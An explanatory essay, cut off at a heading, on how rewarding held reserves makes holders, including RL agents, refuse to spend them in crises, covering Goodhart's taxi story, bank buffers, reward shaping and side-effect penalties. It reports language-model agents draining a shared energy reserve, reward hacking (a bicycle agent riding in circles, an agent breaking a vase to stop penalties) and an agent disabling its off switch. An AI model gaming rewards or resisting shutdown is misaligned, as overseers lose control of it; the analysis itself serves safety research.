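# Objectives that reward holding reserves discourage spending them in a crisis

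## What reserves are for and how objectives come to reward holding them

A reserve, or buffer, is a stock that someone keeps above present needs to absorb a shock. Banks keep cash and government bonds against sudden withdrawals, hospitals keep some beds empty, and operators of computing services keep machines free for a surge in demand. In quiet times the bed or the bond could earn more in another use, so holders tend to run reserves down. Regulators, boards and designers of AI systems therefore often reward holders for the size of the reserve, or punish them when it falls. When a shock comes, spending the reserve lowers the holder's reward, so a holder who follows the incentive may leave the reserve untouched while the shock does harm that the reserve could have prevented.

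### The last taxi

The standard illustration comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on banking. In *Liquidity Risk Management* (2007), he tells of a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and finds a taxi. The driver turns him away because local bylaws require one taxi to stand ready at the station at all times. Goodhart concludes that "Required liquidity is not true, usable liquidity". Liquidity here means assets that a bank can turn into cash quickly without losing much of their value. He was writing in October 2007, while the Bank of England was lending billions to the failing mortgage bank Northern Rock.

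The story has several versions. Darst, Gurrieri and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Taxi*, note that writers have attributed it to various economists, including Milton Friedman. Tallman (2026), discussing *Like Taxi Drivers Disappearing in the Rain?*, sets it at a London airport on a wet night, with Goodhart himself as the passenger. In this version, the driver has to wait for the next cab, and none comes.

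A minimum is the level of reserves the rules require, and the buffer is anything above it, which the holder can spend without breaking the rules. If a station must always keep one taxi and has only one, it has no buffer. If it had a second taxi, that one could leave. Darst and colleagues apply this distinction to the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's liquid assets by the net cash it would lose over 30 days of stress. Where the minimum is 100%, a bank at 120% has 20 percentage points to spend and a bank at 105% has only 5, though both comply. In March 2020, when firms rushed to draw on their credit lines, banks with large buffers gave 10.5% more credit to the firms with the most undrawn credit. Once the researchers included both the buffer and the overall level of the ratio, the overall level explained none of the difference in lending.

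Preliminary results in *Like Taxi Drivers Disappearing in the Rain?* (Carlson and Rieder, 2026) suggest that a required minimum can discourage banks from spending reserves without preventing it. The paper studies New York banks between 1888 and 1912, when members of the city's clearing house had to hold coin and notes worth at least 25% of deposits. In ordinary months, a bank's reserve ratio responded only about half as strongly to changes in deposits once it had fallen below 25%. In periods of stress, members still let their ratios fall, by just under 2 percentage points on average.

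A floor is any level that the holder will not go below, whether or not the rules allow it. Bank regulators have tried to keep minimums from becoming floors by setting "usable" buffers, which banks may go below, and "releasable" buffers, which an authority can lower in a crisis.

### Reward, policy and discounting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by interacting with its surroundings, has exact terms for these incentives. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and after each action it receives a number called a reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a policy, the agent's way of choosing actions, as a mapping from states to actions, which may fix one action for each state or give probabilities over several. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

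Later rewards usually count for less in that total. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away is worth about 35 today, and at γ = 0.5 it is worth about 0.1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards. These terms can also describe people. For example, a bank treasurer with an annual bonus has a reward, a policy and a fairly short horizon.

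A drawdown is spending part of the reserve for any reason, and rebuilding is restoring the reserve afterward. Erosion is a fall in the reserve that brings less benefit than the value of keeping those units for later shocks. Hoarding is keeping or adding to the reserve when spending from it would do more good. A ledger shows drawdowns and rebuilding, but identifying erosion or hoarding requires a judgement about value. Suppose two hospitals each use up forty days of stored oxygen in a month, one to keep patients alive and the other because nobody repaired a leak. The drawdowns are equal, but the leak is plainly erosion.

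### Why a designer would reward reserves at all

An agent that earns reward from using a system can gain by running it down to just above the collapse point, even if collapse carries a large penalty, which is the obvious way to protect the system. At that point the agent has incurred no penalty, but the next shock breaks the system.

Suppose a system has a margin of 30 units, enough to survive one shock, and the agent can sell the margin for 30 points. Without it, any shock causes a collapse that costs 1,000 points. If shocks arrive with probability p in each period and the agent never restores the margin, the expected discounted penalty is

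1,000 × γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p at 2% and γ at 0.95, this comes to about 275 points, and the agent keeps the margin. If γ is 0.5 instead, the figure drops to about 20 and the agent sells. It also sells at γ = 0.95 if a run of calm years has led it to estimate p at 0.1%, because the expected penalty is then only about 19 points. A penalty for collapse therefore protects the reserve only if the agent looks far enough ahead and estimates the frequency of shocks fairly well. A designer who doubts that the agent will do both has a reason to reward the reserve directly.

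The holder may also expect someone else to pay for the collapse. Goodhart thought that banks had come to rely on central banks for cash in a crisis and had stopped keeping their own. Liquid assets made up about 30% of British clearing banks' total assets in the 1950s. By 2007, cash was about 0.5% of total liabilities and other traditional liquid assets were about 1%. Capital had also been declining until the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, agreed on capital standards in the 1980s. The committee tried but failed to agree on liquidity standards in the same decade, and liquidity kept declining.

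In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward, a cost, and a limit on the expected total of discounted cost. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every policy with the highest unrestricted reward would break the limit, then every best policy within the limit uses all of it. If a permitted policy left some of the limit unused, the agent could mix in a small share of an unrestricted best policy, visiting that policy's states and actions slightly more often. The mixture would earn more reward and, if the share were small enough, still respect the limit, so the original policy could not have been the best. When the cost is the amount by which the reserve falls short of full, this result means that the best permitted policy runs the reserve down as far as the limit allows, even in quiet times.

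The limit in the theorem, however, applies to an expected total over time, so the result does not determine the stock's level on a given day. And if the designer chose the limit with future shocks in mind, it already includes the safety margin, so using the whole allowance does no harm. Fan and colleagues regard an unused allowance as a chance to earn more reward, and their algorithm pushes the policy towards the limit from the safe side. That is sensible if the limit is right, but it removes the reserve if the limit marks the collapse point.

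A system needs a margin even if checks show that it has not yet collapsed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy every constraint now from states in which the policy will keep satisfying them. A system in the first group but not the second is safe now but heading towards a violation.

Language models have drained a reserve in this way in an experiment. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, act as electricity users sharing an energy reserve. Each agent had to keep its own service going. It was not explicitly told to preserve the reserve and could not communicate with the others. It could store energy privately, contribute to the reserve, cut its demand or draw on the shared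 stock. All three models preserved the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed the fastest rate at which the reserve could refill. When demand was 1.2 times that rate, the average reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest within five to seven rounds. Fallback energy use then rose and storage capacity shrank, which harmed the same agents.

The agents could have avoided this, since the researchers calculated that with a discount factor of 0.95 the reserve would last even if each user looked only after its own service. The models behaved much like users in the calculations that gave later service less weight. The simulation is stylised, and sharing a stock without communication is a special setting. Still, the result counts against the hope that an agent with a stake in continued service will look after the reserve unprompted.

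### Five ways to write the protection into an objective

Designers have five usual ways to protect a reserve. In the formulas, R is the reserve's current size and k sets the strength of a penalty or reward.

- A bonus per unit held adds βR to the agent's reward in every period, where β is the reserve bonus.
- A penalty below a line L subtracts k × max(0, L − R), so that only a shortfall counts.
- A hard constraint tells the agent to maximise its other reward subject to R ≥ M, where M is the minimum.
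- A penalty for deviating from a set level T subtracts k × |R − T|, which counts a surplus as well as a shortfall.
- A reward for options kept open adds k × N, where N measures how many future states or goals the agent can still reach.

A penalty can take effect before an agent breaks a rule. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) found that training is often unstable near a constraint, and adds an incentive that takes effect before the agent reaches it. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual method for correcting the agent only after a violation, and also penalizes the policy as it nears the limit. Early penalties help to prevent accidents. Applied to a reserve, they also penalize the holder for drawing on stock above the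 required minimum, which the rules leave it free to use.

Goodhart also wanted the consequences of falling below a required minimum to be gradual. He preferred principles to fixed ratios, but argued that any required ratio needs a ladder of sanctions that get tougher as the shortfall grows. Without one, he thought, a minimum makes both lenient supervision and credit crunches more likely.

The set-level penalty has a counterpart in biological models of how animals regulate hunger or thirst. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that an agent rewarded for reducing its bodily needs is in effect minimising its distance from a set point, and mentions a variant in which the set point moves. If the set point is fixed and the penalty applies on both sides of it, an agent would have reason to use up a surplus. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*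 (2025) gives the contrasting example of an animal that has eaten well, which does not make itself hungry again to get back to the threshold. Penalising only the shortfall removes the incentive to use up a surplus, but leaves the agent just as reluctant to fall below the set point in a crisis.

None of the five formulas has a term for what spending a unit achieved. R falls by one whether the unit kept a hospital ward running or was wasted, so some other part of the objective has to count any benefit.

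### Refusal, delay and hoarding

Three failures can follow. Like the taxi driver, the holder may refuse to spend when the shock arrives. It may delay recovery by rebuilding the reserve too early, with resources still needed for repairs. Or it may hoard, keeping or adding to a stock that would do more good elsewhere.

Banks have been reluctant to spend their reserves, though the evidence does not always show that this was a mistake. In the Bank of England speech *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*, Saporta (2022) describes an exercise in which banks had to plan for a severe loss of cash. Most planned to finish with a liquidity coverage ratio above 100%, even though British rules attach no automatic restrictions to falling below that level. Their defensive actions included cutting loans to households and businesses. Saporta also reports that banks try to rebuild the ratio quickly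 after a fall because they fear a bad market reaction, and that they tend to hoard liquid assets collectively because none wants to be the first to spend heavily.

Refusing to spend reserves is sometimes correct, because a unit saved today may prevent more harm later than it would now. The driver at the station would be right to wait if the next person to arrive were likely to need a ride to a hospital. Nobody in a crisis knows how long it will last, and Saporta accepts that banks may rationally hold back for that reason.

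A reserve can also be useful without being spent. Diamond and Kashyap (2016), in *Liquidity Requirements, Liquidity Choice and Financial Stability*, point out that forbidding banks to spend their last reserves looks foolish if liquidity rules exist to help banks survive a run, but may make sense if they exist to prevent one. In their model, depositors cannot judge whether a bank holds enough liquid assets to survive a panic. A rule that makes the bank always hold some beyond what it needs for ordinary withdrawals can reassure depositors enough that they have no reason to run, so an unspent reserve is not by itself evidence of hoarding. The case for such a rule is limited, though, because the best regulation in the model would vary from bank to bank and would not copy the ratios that regulators adopted.

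## How a reward for the stock changes the choice to spend

Spending a unit of reserve now prevents an amount of harm v, while keeping it for a later shock prevents λ on average, after discounting. An agent that cares only about preventing harm therefore spends the unit when v is greater than λ.

Now add a bonus of β per period for each unit the agent still holds. If it spends a unit, it gives up β in this period, γβ in the next and γ²β in the one after, until something replaces the unit after n periods. The lost bonuses add up to

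β + γβ + γ²β + … + γⁿ⁻¹β = β(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ),

so the agent spends only when

v > λ + β(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

Whenever v lies between λ and this higher threshold, spending would prevent more harm than keeping, and the agent keeps the unit anyway.

### A reservoir in a drought

Suppose an agent manages a town's reservoir. In the current drought, each unit of water it releases prevents 5 points of harm, and each unit it keeps would prevent 3 points in later droughts. Rain will refill the reservoir in ten months, so λ, the value of keeping a unit, counts only harm prevented in droughts that might come before then. The agent should release the water.

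However, if it discounts at 0.95 a month and earns a bonus of 0.3 per unit per month, it loses 2.41 points in bonuses for each unit it releases. It will release water only if v is above 5.41. Since v is 5, it releases none, and the town suffers 2 points of avoidable harm for every unit that stays in the reservoir.

The agent starts refusing to spend when β reaches about 0.25, because the bonuses it would lose then equal the 2-point gap between v and λ. Each bonus is small compared with 5 points of harm, but the agent would lose one every month until the rain came. The table shows how this threshold changes with the length of the wait, with λ held at 3. In practice, a slower refill would also raise λ.

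| Months until refill | Bonuses lost at β = 0.3 | Agent releases water if v exceeds | β at which it refuses when v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.30 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 3.86 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 5.41 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 4.25 | 7.25 | 0.14 |
| Never | 6.00 | 9.00 | 0.10 |

The bonus counts the unit's usefulness a second time. A full reservoir is valuable because of later droughts, and λ already includes them. Suppose the designer works out that a stored unit is worth 3 points over the ten months and sets the bonus at about 0.37 a month so that it adds up to the same value. The agent then counts 3 points for the harm from later droughts and another 3 for the bonus, so it releases water only when v exceeds 6. The same bonus would be right for an agent that otherwise ignored later droughts, because nothing else in its objective would represent them.

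A main reason to add a bonus for holding reserves is that some agents are short-sighted, but the bonus affects those agents least. With a bonus of 0.3, an agent that spends a unit that is never replaced loses future bonuses worth 0.6 points at γ = 0.5 and 30 points at γ = 0.99. The bonus therefore most discourages spending by the far-sighted agent, which would probably have kept a sensible reserve without it.

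The formula gives the most that the bonus can add, because it counts all ten months of bonuses. An agent that keeps the unit may release it in a later drought and miss the remaining bonuses. The difference is small when later use is unlikely. For example, λ would be 3 if each month brought a chance of just under 0.9% of a severe drought in which one unit prevented 50 points of harm. Releasing the unit now would then lose the agent an expected 2.32 points of bonuses, and it would still refuse. If it expected to need the unit within a month or two, the bonus would deter it much less.

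### Bonuses, lines and hard minimums

Other ways of protecting the reserve change the decision differently. Suppose the reservoir holds 80 units, the town could use 40 of them, and the designer wants to protect the last 60. Rain is ten months away, and λ is still 3 for every unit. The table shows how many units the agent releases in a moderate drought (v = 5) and a severe one (v = 50).

| Protection | Units released, moderate drought | Units released, severe drought |
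|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Bonus of 0.3 a month per unit held | 0 | 40 |
| Penalty of 0.3 a month per unit below 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Fine of 10 a month for being below 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Hard minimum of 60 | 20 | 20 |

The bonus blocks every release in the moderate drought and none in the severe one. Its damage is limited because the agent never withholds a unit when doing so would cause more than 2.41 points of net harm.

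When the objective penalizes a stock below a set line, the benefit needed to justify releasing one more unit jumps at that line. The agent treats the first 20 units correctly. For the next unit the threshold rises from 3 to 5.41, so in the moderate drought the agent won't draw the reservoir below the line. An agent that plans ahead may also stop releasing slightly above the line, because a release now makes the next drought more likely to push the reservoir below 60.

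A fixed fine produces a different jump. The agent loses 80 points in total over the ten months if it goes below the line, whether the shortfall is one unit or twenty. In the moderate drought, each unit released brings a net gain of 2 points, so the agent would need to release more than 40 units below the line to outweigh the fine. Once it is below the line, releasing more does not increase the fine. Goodhart's ladder of sanctions avoids this all-or-nothing choice.

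A hard minimum applies regardless of severity. In the severe drought, it holds back 20 units that would each have prevented 47 points more harm now than later, a loss of 940 points. It would hold back the same 20 units even if v were 5,000. The protected water can do good only by being held, like the unspent reserve in Diamond and Kashyap's model of bank runs.

Holding λ at 3 for every unit simplifies the comparison. In practice, λ rises as the reservoir empties, because the remaining water has to cover more urgent needs. Even an agent with no bonus or penalty would stop releasing water once λ reached v.

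### Saving for need and saving for its own sake

Economists have studied the same difference in household saving. In models of buffer-stock saving, a household holds wealth because a loss of income might otherwise force it to cut its spending. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) describes a household impatient enough to run down its wealth if its income were safe. When its income is risky, its desire for protection grows as its wealth shrinks. The household's target wealth is the level at which this desire balances its impatience.

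Carroll (1992) explains that a household above the target plans to spend some of its wealth, while a household below it tries to save. If people become more pessimistic about unemployment, their target rises. The target therefore depends on future need, as the agent's decision does without a bonus. Some households may not have a target, though. Carroll and Shanker show that if a household is not impatient enough relative to the growth of its income, its ratio of wealth to income can rise without limit. Precaution alone can therefore explain a reserve that keeps growing.

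Other models put wealth itself into the utility function, the formula for what the household values. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), Keynes mocked the European upper classes for valuing wealth this way, writing that "the virtue of the cake was that it was never to be consumed". *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (Michaillat and Saez, 2019) quotes him in support of a model in which people enjoy being richer than others.

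They derive the saving condition by asking what happens if a household delays spending one unit. It loses the satisfaction of consuming the unit now, and later it consumes the unit with interest. In the meantime it enjoys owning it. Under the best plan, the loss and the gains are equal. If prices are constant and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, this gives

q / c₀ = γ / c₁ + ω,

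where c₀ and c₁ are consumption in this period and the next, q is today's price of a bond that pays one unit next period, and ω is the satisfaction from holding slightly more wealth. The standard condition has no ω. Adding it makes the right side larger, so the household has to consume less now to restore the balance. In the reservoir, β has the same effect as ω, since both reward possession regardless of the need that the stock will eventually meet.

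The extra term may be large. Michaillat and Saez use a median annual discount rate of 43% from experimental studies, although a typical real interest rate in the United States was about 2%. In their model, the enjoyment of wealth explains the gap. This probably overstates the size of the term, because households in the model face no income risk, and an impatient household may also accept a low return in exchange for protection against shocks.

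The explanations are easier to tell apart in old age, because people then have less future to save for. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) finds no noticeable fall in wealth after 65 among the richest 1% of American households. These households also had only about 10% of their wealth in annuities, which pay an income for life, against roughly 55% for the average household over 65, counting homes. A desire to leave bequests does not seem to explain this. Only 4% of the richest households listed leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving, and almost none of the wealthy elderly without children said they spent more than their income.

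Carroll concludes that these households either want wealth for its own sake or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or status. He acknowledges that the evidence on annuities is inconclusive because annuity markets work badly and old people may be saving for an expensive illness. The data on childless households also come from a small sample.

The choice to spend also depends on how quickly the reward for holding declines. In the two-period model of *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025), the satisfaction from an extra unit of wealth and from an extra unit of consumption both fall as a household gets richer. If the satisfaction from extra wealth falls more slowly, households spend a smaller share of their wealth as they get richer.

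A flat reserve bonus gives the same reward for the thousandth unit as for the first, although the thousandth is much less likely to be needed. When a reservoir is very full, λ may be close to zero, but an agent with a bonus of 0.3 would still refuse any use worth less than about 2.4 points.

### Paying for changes in the reserve

Reinforcement learning has a method of adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it to help agents learn faster from extra rewards, a practice called reward shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

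γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. This is the discounted change in the potential, so the agent earns something for reaching a better state and loses something for leaving it.

Suppose the potential is 6 points for each unit in the reservoir. When the agent releases a unit, the potential falls by 6. When rain replaces the unit ten months later, the potential rises by 6, which is worth 3.59 points when discounted to the time of release. The net loss is 2.41 points, the same as under the bonus of 0.3.

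However, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the payment into the plain change in potential and a holding charge of (1 − γ)Φ per step, which here is 0.3 a month for each unit still in the reservoir. An agent that releases a unit avoids this charge for ten months, which saves it 2.41 points. This gain cancels the loss, so the agent again releases water whenever v exceeds λ.

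The cancellation does not depend on the reservoir. Over a run of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state).

The agent cannot change the initial state. If the potential is bounded and the run is long, discounting makes the final term negligible. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this holds however the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

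Ordinary bonuses lack this guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent rode in circles to collect the reward repeatedly. With a potential, the agent loses as much reward for moving away from the goal as it gains for approaching it, so circling brings no overall advantage. Other forms of shaping can be safe under extra assumptions, but Bahrpeyma notes that only the potential form is safe however the environment behaves.

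A bonus given at each step can also reward delay. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), it may lead an agent to prefer longer runs or put off finishing. A reserve manager who receives a bonus every month until an emergency ends would have a similar reason to prolong it.

Even a potential-based reward can discourage spending at the end of a run. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in tasks of finite length, every final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent is rewarded for what it still holds at the end. In the last month of the reservoir manager's run, stored water has no future value in the manager's objective. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, releasing a unit would still reduce the manager's reward by 0.95 × 6 = 5.70 points, so it would refuse to release one to prevent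 5 points of harm.

The guarantee also covers only the best policies, and an agent still in training may be far from them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. For simple learners that keep a table of values, shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. A reservoir agent would then start out overvaluing full reservoirs and would need experience of droughts to correct the error, which could take a long time if droughts were rare.

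*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives a starker example, in which an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. The shaping potential is more negative farther from the goal, and death resets it to zero. Halfway across, a step into the lava earns 0.5 points of shaping reward at once, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a whole run, death and success bring the same total shaping reward, so only the ordinary reward makes success better than death. A potential that became more negative as a reserve emptied could mislead a learner in the same way, if collapse ended the run and reset the potential to zero.

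For an agent that has learned the best policy, potential-based shaping removes the distortion but adds no protection. Suppose the reservoir agent estimates a stored unit's worth at 1 point when it is really worth 3, and a golf course requests water for a use worth 2. Without shaping, the agent sells the water, which is erosion. With shaping, it still sells the water, however large the potential. The bonus of 0.3 would have raised its threshold for selling to 3.41 and kept the water in the reservoir.

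### A small bonus as a safety margin

The golf course example suggests a defence of the bonus. Agents may often underestimate λ, as the language models in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy experiment seemed to do, and a small bonus could offset such errors while doing little harm.

The argument is sound if the bonus is about the right size. Suppose the true λ is 3 and the agent estimates it at 2. A bonus of 0.125 a month adds almost exactly 1 point over ten months, so the agent makes the right choice every time. A bonus of 0.3 a month raises the threshold to 4.41, so the agent wrongly refuses uses worth between 3 and 4.41 points. If all values of v are equally common, this does about twice as much harm as accepting uses worth between 2 and 3, the error the agent makes without a bonus. In this example, a bonus below about 0.25 a month is better than none, and a larger one is worse than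 none.

However, the right size of bonus is hard to maintain. If the refill took 24 months instead of ten, the bonus of 0.125 would add 1.77 points, and if the refill never came it would add 2.5. The true λ would rise too, but the agent's error in estimating it would not necessarily change by the same amount as the points the bonus adds. An agent that underestimates λ because it is short-sighted also discounts the bonus heavily, so it needs a larger one. At γ = 0.5, adding 1 point takes a bonus of about 0.5, which would add 4 points for an agent with γ = 0.95.

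The agent's error may also disappear during the crisis. An agent that thought droughts were rare would revise its estimate once a drought began. If its λ rose to the correct value of 3, the bonus of 0.125 would raise the threshold to 4, and the agent would refuse uses that it should accept. The designer could suspend the bonus during a crisis, but would need a reliable way to decide when a crisis had begun and ended.

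A more direct remedy is to correct the agent's estimate of λ, for instance by giving the agent a higher probability of drought. This works like pessimism about unemployment in Carroll's model, which raises the household's target only because the household expects to need more protection. The correction shrinks as the danger passes, whereas a bonus continues at the same rate. But the designer must know how the agent forms its forecasts and be able to change them, neither of which is necessary for setting a bonus.

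## AI objectives that reward preserved options or levels

An AI system may look after something that its designer can't count in units, such as a building, a computer network or the choices open to its users. The designer also may not know which parts people will need later. Researchers have proposed objectives for this situation that reward an agent for keeping options open in general, or for keeping some quantity close to a set level. When applied to a reserve, most of these objectives penalize spending, much as a bonus of β per unit does. They differ in the size of the penalty, whether it recurs, and how they treat the harm that the spending prevents.

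### Penalties for closing off options

One group of proposals began with side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal because its reward leaves something out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot whose shortest path runs through a vase. If its reward mentions only the destination and the speed of arrival, it has no reason to walk around the vase. They therefore subtract a penalty for disrupting the environment, so that the agent receives

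task reward − w × d,

where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state and w is the weight of the penalty.

Their measure of d relies on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x, or reach(x, y), is 1 if the agent is already at y, and a discount factor reduces it for every step the agent needs to get there. Without discounting, it is the probability that an agent following the best policy ever gets there. Relative reachability averages the losses over all states:

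d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. A state that has become easier to reach adds zero to the sum, so gains can't make up for losses.

Suppose an agent runs a farm with an orchard and a tank that holds ten units of water. The tank never refills and a dead orchard stays dead. With 11 water levels and two orchard conditions, the farm has 22 states. The agent can pour water away or let the orchard die whenever it likes, and all that matters is whether it can eventually reach a state, not how long that takes.

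One day the orchard will die unless the agent gives it a unit of water. If the agent does nothing, it has a full tank and a dead orchard, and can reach 11 states from there. If it waters the trees, it has nine units and a live orchard, and can reach 20. The only state it can reach after doing nothing but not after watering is a full tank with a dead orchard. If the baseline is doing nothing, an agent that waters the trees is penalized w × 1/22 for losing that state and gets no credit for the ten states it saved.

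Pouring a unit away on a wet day incurs a penalty of w × 2/22, because the agent can no longer reach two states, a full tank with a live orchard and a full tank with a dead one. Relative reachability therefore penalizes waste twice as much as the rescue in this example, but it still penalizes the rescue.

Whether the agent waters the trees depends on its task. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict constraint so that a large reward could justify an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. If the agent's reward for a live orchard exceeds w/22, it will use the water. An agent whose only task is to mend the fences gets no reward for the orchard, so it lets the trees die and incurs no penalty.

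An older measure, unreachability, depends only on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Applied to the tank, it works like the fixed fine for falling below a line, since using the first unit brings the same penalty as using all ten.

If rain were certain to refill the tank eventually, every full-tank state would stay reachable, and an agent that didn't discount would incur no penalty for pouring water away. That calculation ignores the danger to the farm while the tank is low. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a ten-month wait, the reachability of the full-tank states falls to 0.60, a loss of 0.40. Longer waits increase the loss, as they do under the reserve bonus.

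### What the agent's effect is measured against

The penalty depends as much on the baseline as on the measure. The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, here a full tank and a live orchard. Compared with that state, doing nothing in the drought loses 11 of the 22 states and watering loses only two, so this baseline favours watering the orchard.

However, it also makes the agent responsible for changes that people cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent with this baseline therefore takes the dish off the belt, although this doesn't help it reach its goal any faster. An agent looking after a reserve would have the same incentive to stop people from using it, even in an emergency.

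The inaction baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the penalty now recurs. An agent that pours away one unit of water on a wet day incurs a penalty of w/11 in that period and every later one, because the tank would still have been full if the agent had never acted. This is equivalent to a reserve bonus of β = w/11. At a discount factor of 0.95, the penalties add up to 20 times the first one.

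Recurring charges can also lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent can end the charges by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

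Both problems led Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) to introduce the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with that of doing nothing at that one step. The agent then incurs a single penalty of w/11 for the unit it pours away. In terms of the earlier inequality, it spends a unit when v > λ + w/11, the same threshold as under a bonus that it loses for a single period. The penalty no longer grows with the time the tank stays low, but it still applies.

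A one-step comparison can miss slow effects. If an agent opens a valve and the water drains over the next week, each day's lower level becomes part of the next day's baseline. Krakovna and colleagues address this by projecting what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both cases. The whole loss of water then counts against the decision to open the valve.

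### Counting losses, gains or both

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the designer might have wanted the agent to pursue. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent

task reward − w × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The absolute value means that the agent pays for becoming more able to earn these rewards as well as for becoming less able.

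The penalty counts improvements as well as losses because people have to be able to correct the agent. Suppose that doing nothing would let its operators switch it off. If the agent disables the switch, it can earn more of every auxiliary reward than it could while switched off, so a penalty that counted only losses would not penalize it for resisting.

In the orchard, the same rule counts rescuing the trees as a large disruption. Suppose each auxiliary reward pays one point for reaching one of the 22 states. Watering the trees makes one state unreachable and ten others reachable, so the total change is 11. The table compares three ways of counting. Each uses doing nothing at that step as the baseline and averages over all 22 states. In the last column, the tank holds nine units and a passing truck offers one more, just once.

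| Changes that count | Watering the orchard in the drought | Pouring a unit away on a wet day | Accepting the extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Losses and gains | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gains only | 0.45 | 0 | 0.09 |

Counting only gains removes the penalty for lowering the reserve. It also removes the penalty for waste, but it penalizes rebuilding the reserve and still penalizes the rescue, because a live orchard is a gain compared with doing nothing. Dividing by Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing), as Turner and colleagues do, widens the gap in the middle row. The penalty is then w for watering and w/11 for pouring the unit away.

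These figures depend on how finely the designer divides the world into states, and on the assumption that each state matters equally. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. They mostly used randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The default was 30, but five were enough to prevent the damage in the crate test.

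Their grid worlds also include a case where the agent won't give up options for the purpose they serve. Reaching the goal earned one point and ended the run, after which the agent could earn none of the auxiliary rewards. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, which was multiplied by the weight w, leaving a net reward of 1 − w. At the default weight of 0.67, the agent still gained 0.33 by finishing. At any weight above 1, it never finished, because staying put preserved every option. The designer can lower w in the grid worlds, but in an emergency the right weight depends on how much harm the action would prevent.

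In 2020, some of the researchers behind relative reachability proposed a future-task reward, which the agent receives for later tasks it could still complete. This is a version of the reward for options kept open, k × N. On its own, it brings back the sushi restaurant problem, because other people's irreversible actions also make later tasks impossible. The proposal therefore includes a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and excludes any task that this policy could not have completed either.

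The filter removes the agent's incentive to stop others from draining a reserve, but it still discourages the agent from spending the reserve itself. If the neighbours are going to empty the farm's tank, tasks that need a full tank drop out of the count, so the agent has no reason to stop the neighbours. But if the agent itself has to spend the water, those tasks stay in the count because the tank would have stayed full if the agent had done nothing, and the agent loses reward by making them impossible.

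### Measuring what people can still do

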